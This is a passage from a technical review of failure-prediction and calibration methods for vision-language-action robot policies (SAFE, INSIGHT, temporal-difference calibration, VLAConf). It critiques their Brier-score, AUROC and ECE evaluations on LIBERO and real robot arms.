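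Taking a maximum over time creates a further problem on LIBERO, where failed rollouts run to the time limit. Longer rollouts have more windows, so their maximum tends to be higher. If failures had twice as many independent windows as successes, an uninformative score would have an AUROC of 2/3. Tang and colleagues report that the maximum over single steps did worse than the mean, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the result. Comparing rollouts at a fixed step would settle this, and would also test whether the score can warn an operator before the rollout ends.

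*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small transformer to predict when a robot needs help. Its inputs were four uncertainty measures for each token from the π0-FAST policy, including entropy and log-probability. An annotator marked every step at which the proposed action would not advance the task. On 160 real-robot rollouts with tenfold cross-validation, the transformer classified about 89% of steps correctly, while a threshold on entropy classified about 48% correctly. The comparison favours the transformer because Karli and colleagues set the entropy threshold to miss no more than 20% of the calls for help, which produced many false alarms. AUROC would have compared the two scores without depending on a threshold.

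Step labels were also more informative than outcomes. The network trained on step labels found 78% of the marked steps, while one trained only on whether each rollout succeeded found 19%. The outcome-trained network also requested help less often and usually later. Both networks output a number between 0 and 1, but the study evaluates them as yes-or-no triggers, so it doesn't show whether those numbers are calibrated.

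### Policies without token probabilities

Flow-matching policies such as π0 have no token probabilities to average, because they don't assign probabilities to a list of possible actions. They transform random noise, in small steps, into a continuous sequence of movements. One could in principle compute a probability density for the result, but a density can exceed 1 and changes with the units of measurement, so it can't be read as a confidence. π0-FAST does output tokens, but these encode a compressed form of the whole movement. Because a single token doesn't correspond to one action dimension, the dimensions can't be scaled separately as they can with OpenVLA.

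Researchers can instead sample several actions from the same observation and measure how much they disagree. *SAFE* uses the variance of the samples as one of its baselines. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that variance is a poor measure of uncertainty when a task has several good solutions. If five of ten sampled movements pass an obstacle on the left and five on the right, the variance is large even though the policy may handle both routes well. That study therefore uses the entropy of the sampled actions, and *SAFE* tests a similar measure that first sorts them into clusters. Two equal clusters have an entropy of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for ten samples that all differ. Two good routes still give an entropy above zero, so a harmless choice counts as uncertainty, as in the two-step example.

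## Forecasts updated during the rollout: temporal-difference calibration

A predictor trained on rollout outcomes can learn which of a policy's internal signals matter for the task and revise its forecast at every step. Gu and colleagues trained such predictors in June 2025 to tell failures from successes. In April 2026, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reused Gu's data and networks to study calibration, and trained each forecast to match the next one instead of the final outcome. This usually lowered the Brier score on unseen tasks, but several of the scores it improved on were worse than a constant forecast would get.

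### SAFE's networks and rollouts

The networks in *SAFE* take as input the VLA's features, the numbers in its last layer that it turns into an action. When Gu and colleagues projected the features of the policy π0-FAST onto a plane, failed rollouts from different LIBERO tasks fell in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". This policy tended to fail in one way, with unstable actions that moved the arm into strange positions. On a real Franka arm, where the failures were more varied, the projection showed no clear separation.

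One of the two networks is an LSTM, a recurrent network that remembers earlier steps. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 and learns by log loss, with the rollout's final outcome as the target at every step. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which looks at each step separately and adds up its outputs:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t is the feature vector at step t, g is the network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. After t steps, the score can lie anywhere between 0 and t, so it isn't a probability. If the network outputs 0.4 at every step, the score is 40 after 100 steps and 80 after 200, although nothing about the robot's prospects has changed. The score also never falls, so a robot that recovers from a mistake can only slow its growth.

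Dividing the score s_t by t would put it between 0 and 1 but wouldn't make it a probability. The training loss at step t is t − s_t for a failure and s_t for a success. This is an absolute error, so the network minimizes its expected loss by predicting certain failure whenever failure is more likely than success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore left this version out of their Brier comparison and retrained the MLP with log loss.

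On LIBERO-10, three policies were each run for 500 rollouts. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%. On the Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, with 60 rollouts each. For both datasets, Gu and colleagues treated three random tasks as unseen and repeated the random selection several times. The LSTM's AUROC on the Franka arm was 0.773 on seen tasks and 0.587 on unseen ones. *SAFE* reports AUROC and alarm accuracy, but no Brier score or ECE.

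### The sequential Brier score and the value function

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give each step of a rollout its own Brier score. Let S be 1 if the rollout eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let h_t be the history up to step t, meaning everything observed and done so far. If f(h_t) is the forecast of success, the sequential Brier score at step t is

BS(t) = E[(f(h_t) − S)²].

For rollouts with the same history h, let v(h) be the share that will succeed. As with the ordinary Brier score, their expected score is a sum of two terms:

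E[(f(h) − S)² | h] = (f(h) − v(h))² + v(h)(1 − v(h)).

It is lowest when f(h) = v(h), so the best forecast after every history is the probability of success given that history.

In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the total reward the policy is expected to earn from the current situation onwards. If the robot earns 1 for finishing the task and nothing otherwise, the expected reward is 1 × v(h) + 0 × (1 − v(h)) = v(h), the probability of success. Learning a calibrated and fully informed success forecast is therefore the same problem as learning the value function, so methods for learning value functions can also be used to learn the forecast.

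The theorem in the paper also covers other rewards, but the expected reward is then no longer a probability. For example, a robot might earn a point for each of three cups and need two points to succeed. It could score three points half the time and none otherwise, or two points three quarters of the time and none otherwise. The expected score is 1.5 points either way, but the chance of success is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second.

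Even the best forecast has an expected Brier score above zero unless the history determines the outcome. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, twice from each of 500 starting states. The two outcomes differed in 4% of cases, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic on a busy processor. Two independent runs with success probability v differ with probability 2v(1 − v), which is twice the unavoidable part of the Brier score, v(1 − v). No forecast made from those starting states could therefore be expected to score below about 0.02.

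The unavoidable part of the Brier score shrinks on average as the rollout continues. Suppose a robot reaching for a cup has a 75% chance of a good grasp. It succeeds 80% of the time after a good grasp and 20% of the time otherwise. Before the grasp, the best forecast of success is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, with an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228. After the grasp, the best forecast is 0.8 or 0.2, and the expected score is 0.16 either way. The first forecast is the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. The value function has this property at every step, and temporal-difference training uses it.

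Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used their predictor to choose among ten candidate actions, after simulating each of them one step ahead. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on three unseen tasks to 55%. But a value function applies to only one policy, and the robot follows a different policy once the predictor helps choose its actions, so the forecasts need to be checked again.

### Learning from the final outcome or from the next forecast

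Training every step on the final outcome, as in SAFE's LSTM, is called Monte Carlo training in reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference (TD) training uses the outcome only at the last step, T. At every earlier step, the target is the network's own forecast for the next step:

loss = Σ (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − S)²,

where the sum covers all steps before T. The symbol f⁻ stands for a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while before the training program updates it. Without this copy, every update would also move the targets.

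Suppose a three-step rollout ends in failure, and the network's current forecasts of failure are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. For simplicity, each update moves a forecast halfway to its target.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of failure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast after the update | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| TD target | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Forecast after the update | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

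Monte Carlo training treats all three steps as equally strong evidence of failure, even if the robot did nothing wrong until step 3. TD training raises the first forecast only slightly, to reflect the higher risk at step 2. On the next pass, the targets for the first two steps are 0.55 and 0.85, so the effect of the failure gradually reaches the earlier steps.

If the network's inputs contained everything relevant to the outcome, Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) training would lead to the same probabilities with unlimited data. They can differ a lot when data are scarce. Suppose a cup starts on the left in 16 rollouts, of which 4 fail, and on the right in 4 rollouts, of which 3 fail. At steps 2 and 3, the cup is in the gripper and the network's inputs are the same in all 20 rollouts. Monte Carlo training gives a failure forecast of 0.25 for a cup that starts on the left and 0.75 for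 one that starts on the right. With TD training, the network first learns that 7 of the 20 rollouts with a cup in the gripper fail, and then forecasts 0.35 for both starting positions.

If the starting position no longer matters once the robot holds the cup, TD training gives the better estimate. Its estimate of 0.35 comes from 20 outcomes and has a standard error of about 0.11, compared with about 0.24 for an estimate from the 4 right-hand rollouts. If a cup from the right leaves the arm overstretched in a way that the network can't detect, the forecast of 0.35 is wrong for both sides, and more data won't correct it. TD training therefore reduces noise but can add bias. A network with memory can reduce the bias by storing the cup's starting position.

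Intermediate versions mix the two kinds of target. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested two of them with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, as well as a version with log loss. The simple one-step method above had the lowest Brier score. They did not test Monte Carlo training with squared error, so their results do not separate the effect of the targets from that of the loss.

In one successful rollout, the TD-trained forecast of failure changed plausibly as the robot put a can of soup and a can of sauce in a basket. The forecast rose around step 140, when the arm got stuck while dropping the first can, fell after the arm recovered around step 275, and rose again at step 336 as the robot reached for the second can. Forecasts from networks trained on the final outcome were smoother and responded less to such events. We can't tell from one example whether the forecast was too high or too low at these peaks.

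### Brier scores on unseen tasks

The main study covers six combinations of policy and robot. Four use LIBERO-10, with OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 and UniVLA. The fifth uses the Franka rollouts, and the sixth uses 532 rollouts of OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, from the data released with *SAFE*. For each combination, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues randomly split the tasks into seen and unseen 21 times, retraining the predictors each time. Three tasks were unseen on LIBERO and the Franka arm, and two on the WidowX.

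The table shows the average Brier scores on unseen tasks for SAFE's LSTM trained in each of the two ways. For each set, the constant predictor's score is q(1 − q), where q is that set's overall failure rate.

| Policy and robot | Constant predictor | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 |
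| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

TD training improved the score in five of the six cases, but the Monte Carlo version is often a weak baseline, beating the constant predictor in only two. For π0, TD training improved the score from 0.172 to 0.097, but a little over a third of that gain only brings the score level with the constant predictor's 0.146. For UniVLA, which fails in 9.4% of rollouts, even the TD-trained network does worse than the constant predictor.

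The constant forecast is calculated from all tasks, including the unseen ones. An operator would have to estimate it from the seen tasks alone. If the failure rates of the ten LIBERO tasks had a standard deviation of 0.15, this would raise the constant's expected Brier score by only about 0.005, so UniVLA's TD-trained network would probably still score worse.

The exception, π0-FAST on LIBERO, is weak evidence against TD training. The scores of 0.148 and 0.163 differ by less than their standard deviations across the 21 divisions, which are 0.042 and 0.060. The divisions also reuse the same ten tasks and 500 rollouts, so they aren't 21 independent experiments. For π0, the standard deviation fell from 0.095 with Monte Carlo training to 0.033 with TD training, which suggests that Monte Carlo training produced very poor scores on some choices of tasks and that TD training prevented much of this.

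The study also retrained the MLP and a recurrent network that reads only action or token probabilities. TD training had the lower Brier score in 15 of the 17 matched comparisons on unseen tasks. It did worse with the LSTM on π0-FAST and with the MLP on the WidowX arm, where the score rose from 0.164 to 0.169. On π0-FAST in LIBERO, TD training with token probabilities reached 0.141, better than either version of the LSTM.

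A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or better discrimination, and the AUROCs help distinguish the two. For π0, the LSTM's AUROC on unseen tasks rose from 0.650 to 0.829, so TD training made it much better at separating failures from successes. The AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.651 for OpenVLA on LIBERO and from 0.681 to 0.643 for UniVLA, even though the Brier scores improved, so those improvements probably came from better calibration. The paper plots ECE over time but includes no reliability curves, which would show whether the forecasts were too high, too low or too extreme.

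Another test on LIBERO varied the number of failures in the training data. The Brier score on unseen tasks was 0.097 with all of the failures, 0.100 with 30% of them and 0.135 with 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.770 and then 0.595. The appendix labels the policy in this test π0-FAST, but the first row of results repeats the main result for π0. If the policy was π0, the full training set contained about 37 failures, so the Brier score was nearly the same with about 11 failures but worse with about 4.

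Changing the robot had a much larger effect. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on OpenVLA's action probabilities in LIBERO and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm, where its AUROC was 0.537 and its Brier score 0.413. A predictor trained on other WidowX tasks had a Brier score of 0.192 on the same arm, and a constant forecast of LIBERO's failure rate would have scored about 0.25. Since the transferred forecasts hardly separated failures from successes, nearly all of the excess over 0.25 must be miscalibration. The forecasts were overconfident, with a typical gap of about 0.4 between the forecast and observed failure rates.

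### Balanced sets and balanced losses

Every Franka task has equal numbers of failures and successes by design, so the best constant forecast is 0.5, which has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whichever tasks are unseen. The Monte Carlo network scored 0.288, so replacing all its forecasts with 0.5 would have improved its score. Only the further improvement from 0.25 to the TD network's 0.215 required information about the rollouts.

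Balancing each task has the advantage that a predictor can't improve its score by recognising hard tasks, because every task has the same failure rate. It has to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task, which may partly explain why the predictors did poorly on this set.

Calibration on a balanced set doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Suppose that a predictor outputs 0.7 for half the rollouts of a balanced set and 0.3 for the other half, and that both forecasts are correct. It then outputs 0.7 for 70% of failures and for 30% of successes. In ordinary use, only 10% of attempts fail:

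| | Balanced set, 100 rollouts | Ordinary use, 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at forecast 0.7 | 35 of 50 (0.70) | 7 of 34 (0.21) |
| Failures at forecast 0.3 | 15 of 50 (0.30) | 3 of 66 (0.05) |
| Brier score of the predictor | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the constant predictor | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The predictor's Brier score stays at 0.21 and its AUROC at 0.70, although its forecasts are now far too high and a constant forecast scores much better. Correcting for the new base rate with Bayes' rule, as before, divides the odds of failure by 9. This lowers the forecasts to 0.21 and 0.05 and its Brier score to 0.084, which is only 0.006 better than the constant forecast, compared with 0.04 better on the balanced set.

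The correction requires the true failure rate, which the balanced data don't show. Neither paper reports how many attempts it took to collect the 30 failures and 30 successes for each Franka task, so readers can't make the correction. A laboratory that counts all its attempts, including those it discards, can publish the rate alongside the balanced data.

Choosing the tasks can have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues left out the Coke can pickup task from the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. This makes sense for a study of failures, but it raises the failure rate above what a user with a normal mix of tasks would see.

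A training loss can also create an artificial balance. Gu and colleagues gave failed and successful rollouts the same total weight by dividing each one's loss by the frequency of its class. If the overall failure rate is q, a log loss with these weights is lowest when

forecast odds = true odds × (1 − q)/q.

The π0 rollouts of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues fail 17.8% of the time, so the weights multiply the odds of failure by 4.6. A network with no information would forecast 0.5 instead of 0.178 and get a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.146. A situation with a true risk of 0.1 would get a forecast of 0.34. The weights don't change the order of the forecasts, so they don't affect AUROC, but they make the probabilities too high.

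Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe the same weights in their appendix, but the TD loss in their algorithm omits them. If only the Monte Carlo networks used the weights, omitting them from the TD loss could explain part of the improvement for π0 and UniVLA, the two policies that fail least often. It couldn't explain the improvement on the Franka arm, where the classes are already balanced, and it would explain little on the WidowX arm, where 54% of rollouts fail. Platt scaling of the Monte Carlo forecasts would also have removed most of the distortion, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

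### Which rollouts chose the settings

No evaluation set in either study stayed completely untouched. *SAFE* used its seen-task evaluation rollouts to choose settings and took the best result over all the random divisions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues were more careful, searching for the best settings on two divisions and fixing them before adding 19 more.

According to the appendix, the search used held-out rollouts from the seen tasks. On LIBERO, the only such rollouts are the 140 that also provide the seen-task scores. Those scores are therefore partly scores on tuning data and deserve less weight.

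The unseen tasks are cleaner evaluation data, because within a division the network isn't trained on them and the search doesn't score it on them. But, as in *SAFE*, a task that is unseen in one division is often seen in another. With two random tuning divisions, each LIBERO task has a 91% chance of being seen at least once, so most of the "unseen" rollouts come from tasks that also helped to choose the learning rate and other settings. The reported averages cover all 21 divisions, including the two used for tuning.

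This leak is probably small, since information can pass from one division to another only through a few settings. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose the settings of the TD networks for the lowest Brier score, but chose those of SAFE's networks without TD for the highest AUROC. They searched 90 combinations for TD training of the LSTM with OpenVLA on LIBERO, which gave them plenty of opportunity to find settings that suit the Brier score. Part of TD training's advantage may come from this difference in tuning. The researchers could avoid both problems by tuning the two methods for the Brier score on some tasks and scoring them once on tasks that appeared in no tuning division.

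### When the length of a rollout gives away its outcome

LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout runs to the time limit, which is 520 steps on LIBERO-10. Gu and colleagues point out that a predictor that only counts steps would detect failures perfectly if scores were compared at the end of each rollout. SAFE's accumulating score would also benefit from this difference in length. With a constant output of 0.4 per step, it would end at 80 for a success after 200 steps and at 200 for a failure after 500.

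Comparing rollouts at the same fraction of their length doesn't solve this, because the halfway point comes later in a failure. If successes end near step 200 and failures at step 500, the halfway point is around step 100 in a success and step 250 in a failure. A predictor can then infer the outcome from the step number, even if the robot hasn't made a mistake yet. A recurrent network can learn to count steps, and its inputs may also show how much time has passed.

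A predictor that uses only elapsed time can be perfectly calibrated among the rollouts still running at each moment. In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts, 40 succeed at step 200, 40 succeed at step 300, and 20 fail at step 500. The predictor would be calibrated if it forecast a failure probability of 0.2 until step 200, 1/3 until step 300 (20 of the remaining 60 rollouts fail), and 1 after that.

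| When the clock is scored | Clock's Brier score | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| At 50% of each rollout | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| At 75% of each rollout | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| At step 100, all rollouts | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| At step 250, the 60 still running | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The clock's predictions seem to improve as the rollout advances when they are scored by fraction of rollout length, with an AUROC of 1 already at the halfway point, but the clock never beats the constant when scored at a fixed step.

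Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot Brier scores against the fraction of the rollout completed. On LIBERO, the scores fall as the rollout advances, but elapsed time alone would also produce this decline. They removed this effect from their AUROCs but do not describe doing so for the Brier curves. In their main table, they report one Brier score per predictor without stating the point in the rollout to which it applies, so the LIBERO values may include some of the same effect. The two real robots provide better evidence because all WidowX rollouts last 50 steps and all Franka rollouts of the same task are equally long. TD training lowered the LSTM's Brier score by 0.060 and 0.073 on these robots, so its advantage doesn't depend on rollout length.

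The most direct remedy is to score forecasts at fixed steps and include only the rollouts still running, since operators don't need forecasts for robots that have already finished. The base rate of failure changes between steps, so the constant predictor needs a new value at each one. In the example, this value is 0.2 at step 100 and 1/3 at step 250. After step 300 only failures remain, so the outcome is already known.

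A simpler method, used for the LIBERO AUROCs in both SAFE and the TD study, cuts every rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task, so that failures and successes have the same number of steps. But a single fast success can then set the limit. If one rollout finishes at step 150 and the other 49 take at least 300, the comparison ignores everything after step 150, including most of the mistakes a monitor should catch. The limits also differ between tasks, so an accumulating score tends to be higher on tasks with a later limit, which can distort an AUROC that pools tasks.

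If the robot continues after it succeeds, as on the WidowX and Franka arms, episodes can have equal length without the cut. The step number then gives no information about the outcome within a task, and no data are lost. But late in the rollout the cameras may show a cup already on the plate or the floor, so the predictor only has to recognise the result. A low Brier score at the last step is therefore much less impressive than one at step 10. It may also overstate performance in ordinary use, where the robot would have stopped after succeeding.

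None of these methods separates early warnings from late recognition of a failure. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise evaluations at fixed times for this reason, and had annotators mark when each failure began. They also object to labelling every step of a failed rollout as a failure, because the network then learns what a robot looks like after it has failed. One of their alternatives trains only on the steps before the failure. The final outcome is still the right label for a probability forecast at those steps, but the forecast now estimates something more useful, the probability of failure given that it hasn't happened yet.

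Elapsed time can be legitimate evidence that a rollout will fail. Gu and colleagues found rollouts that looked fine until the limit and failed only because time ran out. A robot that still has one of two cups to move at step 480 is at risk of failing for that reason, and a good forecast should take the time into account. A useful baseline is therefore a forecast fitted to elapsed time alone on the training rollouts and scored at the same fixed steps as the predictor. Any improvement over this baseline must come from information other than elapsed time.

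## A success probability fitted on separate rollouts: VLAConf

The networks in *SAFE* and the temporal-difference study learned from both successful and failed rollouts, and failures can be expensive to collect on a real robot. VLAConf, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, needs far fewer of them. It first trains a network on successful demonstrations alone to estimate how familiar a situation is. Platt scaling, fitted on a small, separate set of labelled rollouts, then converts this estimate into a probability of success. Because the method reads the policy's internal activations, it also works for flow-matching policies such as π0.5, which have no token probabilities. Before the robot moves, the forecasts are about as good as always predicting the same probability. Halfway through a rollout they often look much better, but some of that improvement may come from how Huang and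 colleagues define "halfway".

### Counting similar successes with random labels

The first stage computes a score that is low in situations the demonstrations cover well and high in unfamiliar ones. Counting exact matches wouldn't work, because no two camera images are identical. Huang and colleagues use a coin-flip network instead. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) introduced it in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, where it rewards a learning agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. In VLAConf, it works as follows:

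1. Give each step of each demonstration a random label made of 64 coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. The label stays the same throughout training.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the situation, using squared error.
3. In a new situation, square the network's 64 outputs and add them up. A large sum means that the situation is unfamiliar.

The labels are pure noise, so the network can fit them only by memorising them. It can memorise the label of a situation that occurs once. If several similar situations have different labels, its best prediction is the average of those labels, which tends towards zero as the number of similar situations grows.

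To see how fast it shrinks, take one of the 64 coins and suppose that n steps look identical to the network, with labels c₁ to cₙ. The prediction v with the lowest squared error is their mean, (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n. Every label has a square of 1, and the product of two different labels is 0 on average, so only the n squares remain:

E[v²] = (1/n²) × (E[c₁²] + … + E[cₙ²]) = n/n² = 1/n.

For n = 1, the network outputs the label itself, and v² is always 1. For n = 4, there are 16 equally likely sets of labels. All four labels agree in 2 of them (v² = 1), three agree in 8 (v² = 1/4), and they split evenly in the other 6 (v² = 0). The average of v² is (2 × 1 + 8 × 1/4)/16 = 1/4.

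A single coin gives only a crude count, since for n = 4 its result can only be 0, 1/4 or 1. Averaging over 64 coins gives 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Huang and colleagues add the squares instead of averaging them, which multiplies every score by 64 but doesn't change the order.

The derivation does not cover n = 0, when a situation is unlike any in the demonstrations. Lobel and colleagues warn that very unfamiliar states tend to score near 0, as if the network had seen them many times, unless the network includes a fixed random component that gives new states a high score from the start. Huang and colleagues mention no such component. If their network lacks one, an unfamiliar scene could get a high predicted probability of success.

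The network's input combines the policy's activations for the camera images and the instruction with the robot's state, such as the position of its hand and the opening of its gripper. It also includes the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted the object. The step number rescales and shifts the other features, so the network compares a situation mainly with demonstrations at the same stage of the task. The policy stays frozen. A forecast takes 65 milliseconds with OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 713 milliseconds for a prompt ensemble.

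VLAConf is based on the assumption that a rollout is more likely to succeed when it resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage. Huang and colleagues argue that the policy learned to imitate these demonstrations, so it should do best where they are dense. However, a situation can be common in successful demonstrations and still be risky. If the arm always approaches a cup from the same position, and the policy then drops the cup 40% of the time, the approach will look familiar whether or not a drop follows. A network trained on failures could learn to recognise the small grip errors that lead to a drop, but VLAConf's network is trained without examples of them.

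### Fifty rollouts for two parameters

The second stage first combines the scores of all steps so far by taking either their mean or their maximum. Huang and colleagues use the maximum for their main results. If u is the combined score, Platt scaling then gives

P(success) = σ(au + b).

For example, when u is averaged over the coins, with a = −4 and b = 3, a score of 0.25 (four similar examples) gives a success probability of 0.88, and a score of 1 (one similar example) gives 0.27.

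In their comparison on π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted a and b on 50 of the 500 rollouts in each suite and evaluated on the other 450. They describe the other calibration sets only as small and separate from the evaluation rollouts. If 10% of rollouts fail, a set of 50 contains about 5 failures. That may be enough to fit two parameters, but the estimate of the slope a will be uncertain.

They also balanced the split by outcome, so the failure rate is nearly the same in both parts. This prevents the drift seen in *CalVLA*, but only by using the outcomes of the evaluation rollouts. The advantage is small here, because with a true failure rate of 0.1, estimating the rate from 50 random rollouts would add only about 0.002 to the expected Brier score of a constant prediction.

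### A low ECE without any information

For π0.5 on LIBERO, a constant forecast of the average success rate had a lower ECE than VLAConf (0.017 against 0.062), but VLAConf had a better AUROC (0.876 against 0.50) and a better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094). Murphy's decomposition explains how VLAConf can have the better Brier score despite its higher ECE. Miscalibration adds at least 0.062² ≈ 0.004 to VLAConf's score, because the average squared calibration gap is at least the square of the average gap, which is the ECE. VLAConf's ability to separate successes from failures lowers the score by about 0.03.

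The small-sample bias of ECE also favours the constant forecast. It puts every rollout in one bin, so with 450 rollouts and a success rate near 0.9, sampling error produces an expected ECE of about 0.01. Perfectly calibrated forecasts spread over ten equal-count bins would have an expected ECE of nearly 0.04, so much of VLAConf's 0.062 could be noise.

The contrast is even larger for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. Halfway through the rollouts, Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensemble had an ECE of 0.022 and a Brier score of 0.180. VLAConf's ECE was about ten times as high, at 0.213, but its Brier score was better, at 0.120. Huang and colleagues explain that Platt scaling had moved nearly all of the ensemble's forecasts close to the average success rate. Always forecasting that rate, 76%, would have given a Brier score of 0.182, only slightly worse than the ensemble's.

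VLAConf itself is still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.213. This miscalibration adds at least 0.045 to its Brier score, so a better map from the model's score to a probability might have lowered the Brier score from 0.120 to about 0.075. The forecasts separate good rollouts from bad ones, but an operator who took them literally would be wrong by 21 percentage points on average.

Some other comparisons are less fair to the rival methods. A method that measures the distance to clusters of successful examples had a Brier score of 0.339 for π0.5, where a constant prediction would have scored about 0.08. Platt scaling can output a constant by setting a to zero, so even a useless score should reach a Brier score near 0.08 after recalibration. Huang and colleagues probably did not apply Platt scaling to this method's output, in which case beating it is weak evidence for VLAConf.

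Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on different rollouts, running the policy again for each one. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.2% of the prompt ensemble's rollouts and 90.2% of VLAConf's. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would have a Brier score of 0.104 on the first set and 0.088 on the second. A difference of 0.016 between the two methods' Brier scores would therefore not show that either is better, and each method should be compared with the constant forecast for its own rollouts.

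### Before the first movement and halfway

The following table shows this comparison for each suite. The constant is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate in VLAConf's own rollouts. The last column gives results for a version of VLAConf that doesn't receive the step number.

| Policy and suite | Constant | VLAConf, before | VLAConf, halfway | No step number, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.120 | 0.191 |
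| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 0.211 | 0.207 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.084 |
| π0.5, Object | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| π0.5, Goal | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.093 |

Before the first movement, VLAConf never beats the constant by more than 0.004. This is unsurprising, since the starting scenes in a suite are very similar and the network has no failures to learn from. Halfway through, its improvements vary widely. For π0.5, VLAConf clearly beats the constant only on Goal, and it does slightly worse on Object.

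The result for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal stands out, with a Brier score that falls from 0.0892 before execution to 0.0073 halfway, at a failure rate of 9.8%. To reach 0.0073, a predictor must be almost certain about nearly every rollout and almost always right. If it forecast only 0 or 1, it could be wrong in no more than 7 rollouts out of 1,000. Without the step number, the halfway score on Goal is 0.0966, about the same as a constant forecast would score on those rollouts. In all six rows, the version without the step number scores within 0.01 of the constant forecast for its own rollouts.

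### Task phase or elapsed time?

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to awareness of the task phase. The step number lets the network recognise when a gripper is open too late in the task, which would otherwise look normal. The improvement could also come from the same leak through rollout length as in the temporal-difference results on LIBERO. In successful rollouts, they measure progress as a fraction of the time until the first success. If they measure failures against the full time limit, the halfway point usually falls at a later step in failures, so the step number VLAConf receives as an input would help reveal the outcome.

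Because of the leak, the coin-flip network's scores could separate successes from failures without reflecting anything about the robot. Suppose a task has 50 demonstrations, and only two are still running at step 150. A successful rollout of 120 steps is scored at step 60, where all 50 demonstrations provide examples. A failed rollout that runs to a limit of 300 steps is scored at step 150, where only two do. Even if the arm looks equally normal in both, the formula gives 1/50 for the success and 1/2 for the failure. Platt scaling then only has to map high scores to failure.

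The comparison without the step number is inconclusive, because removing that number takes away information about both task phase and elapsed time. It is still evidence against one form of leakage, in which longer rollouts tend to have a higher maximum score. If this effect were strong, the version without the step number should have beaten its constants.

Among successful rollouts, those with higher scores took longer to succeed. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the score measures an attempt's difficulty. However, if the scores come from the same fraction of each rollout, slower successes are scored at later steps, so a score that simply increased with elapsed time would produce the same pattern.

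Li and colleagues tested how well rollout length alone predicts failure on LIBERO-Spatial. Their policy recomputed its plan a median of 13 times in successful rollouts and 28 times in failures, and this count predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. They then scored four failure detectors after exactly five plans, a point that every rollout reached, and found AUROCs of 0.480, 0.444, 0.539 and 0.629. They caution that with only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, the intervals are too wide to conclude that the detectors are useless.

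For later steps, they compare only the rollouts still running at a fixed step, a method borrowed from survival analysis. Applying it to VLAConf would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would refit the Platt curve at each chosen step, using only calibration rollouts still running then, and score three predictors: VLAConf, VLAConf without the step number, and a constant probability.

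The step number could then no longer indicate the outcome, but it could still help the network interpret the scene. If VLAConf still beats the version without the step number, the task phase matters. If neither version does better than the constant prediction, the halfway results mostly reflect elapsed time. Godwin already scored *CalVLA* at fixed steps, and Huang and colleagues could probably run the test on their existing rollouts.

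Leakage would not explain every result in the table. A clock should help on every suite where failures last much longer than successes, but VLAConf improves only slightly on Object. Awareness of task phase doesn't explain the smaller improvement on Object either.

### A new calibration for every change

Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which alter the original tasks, for instance by moving objects, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. They kept the coin-flip network but refitted the Platt curve for each altered suite. The table gives average Brier scores, with a separate constant for each suite or kind of change.

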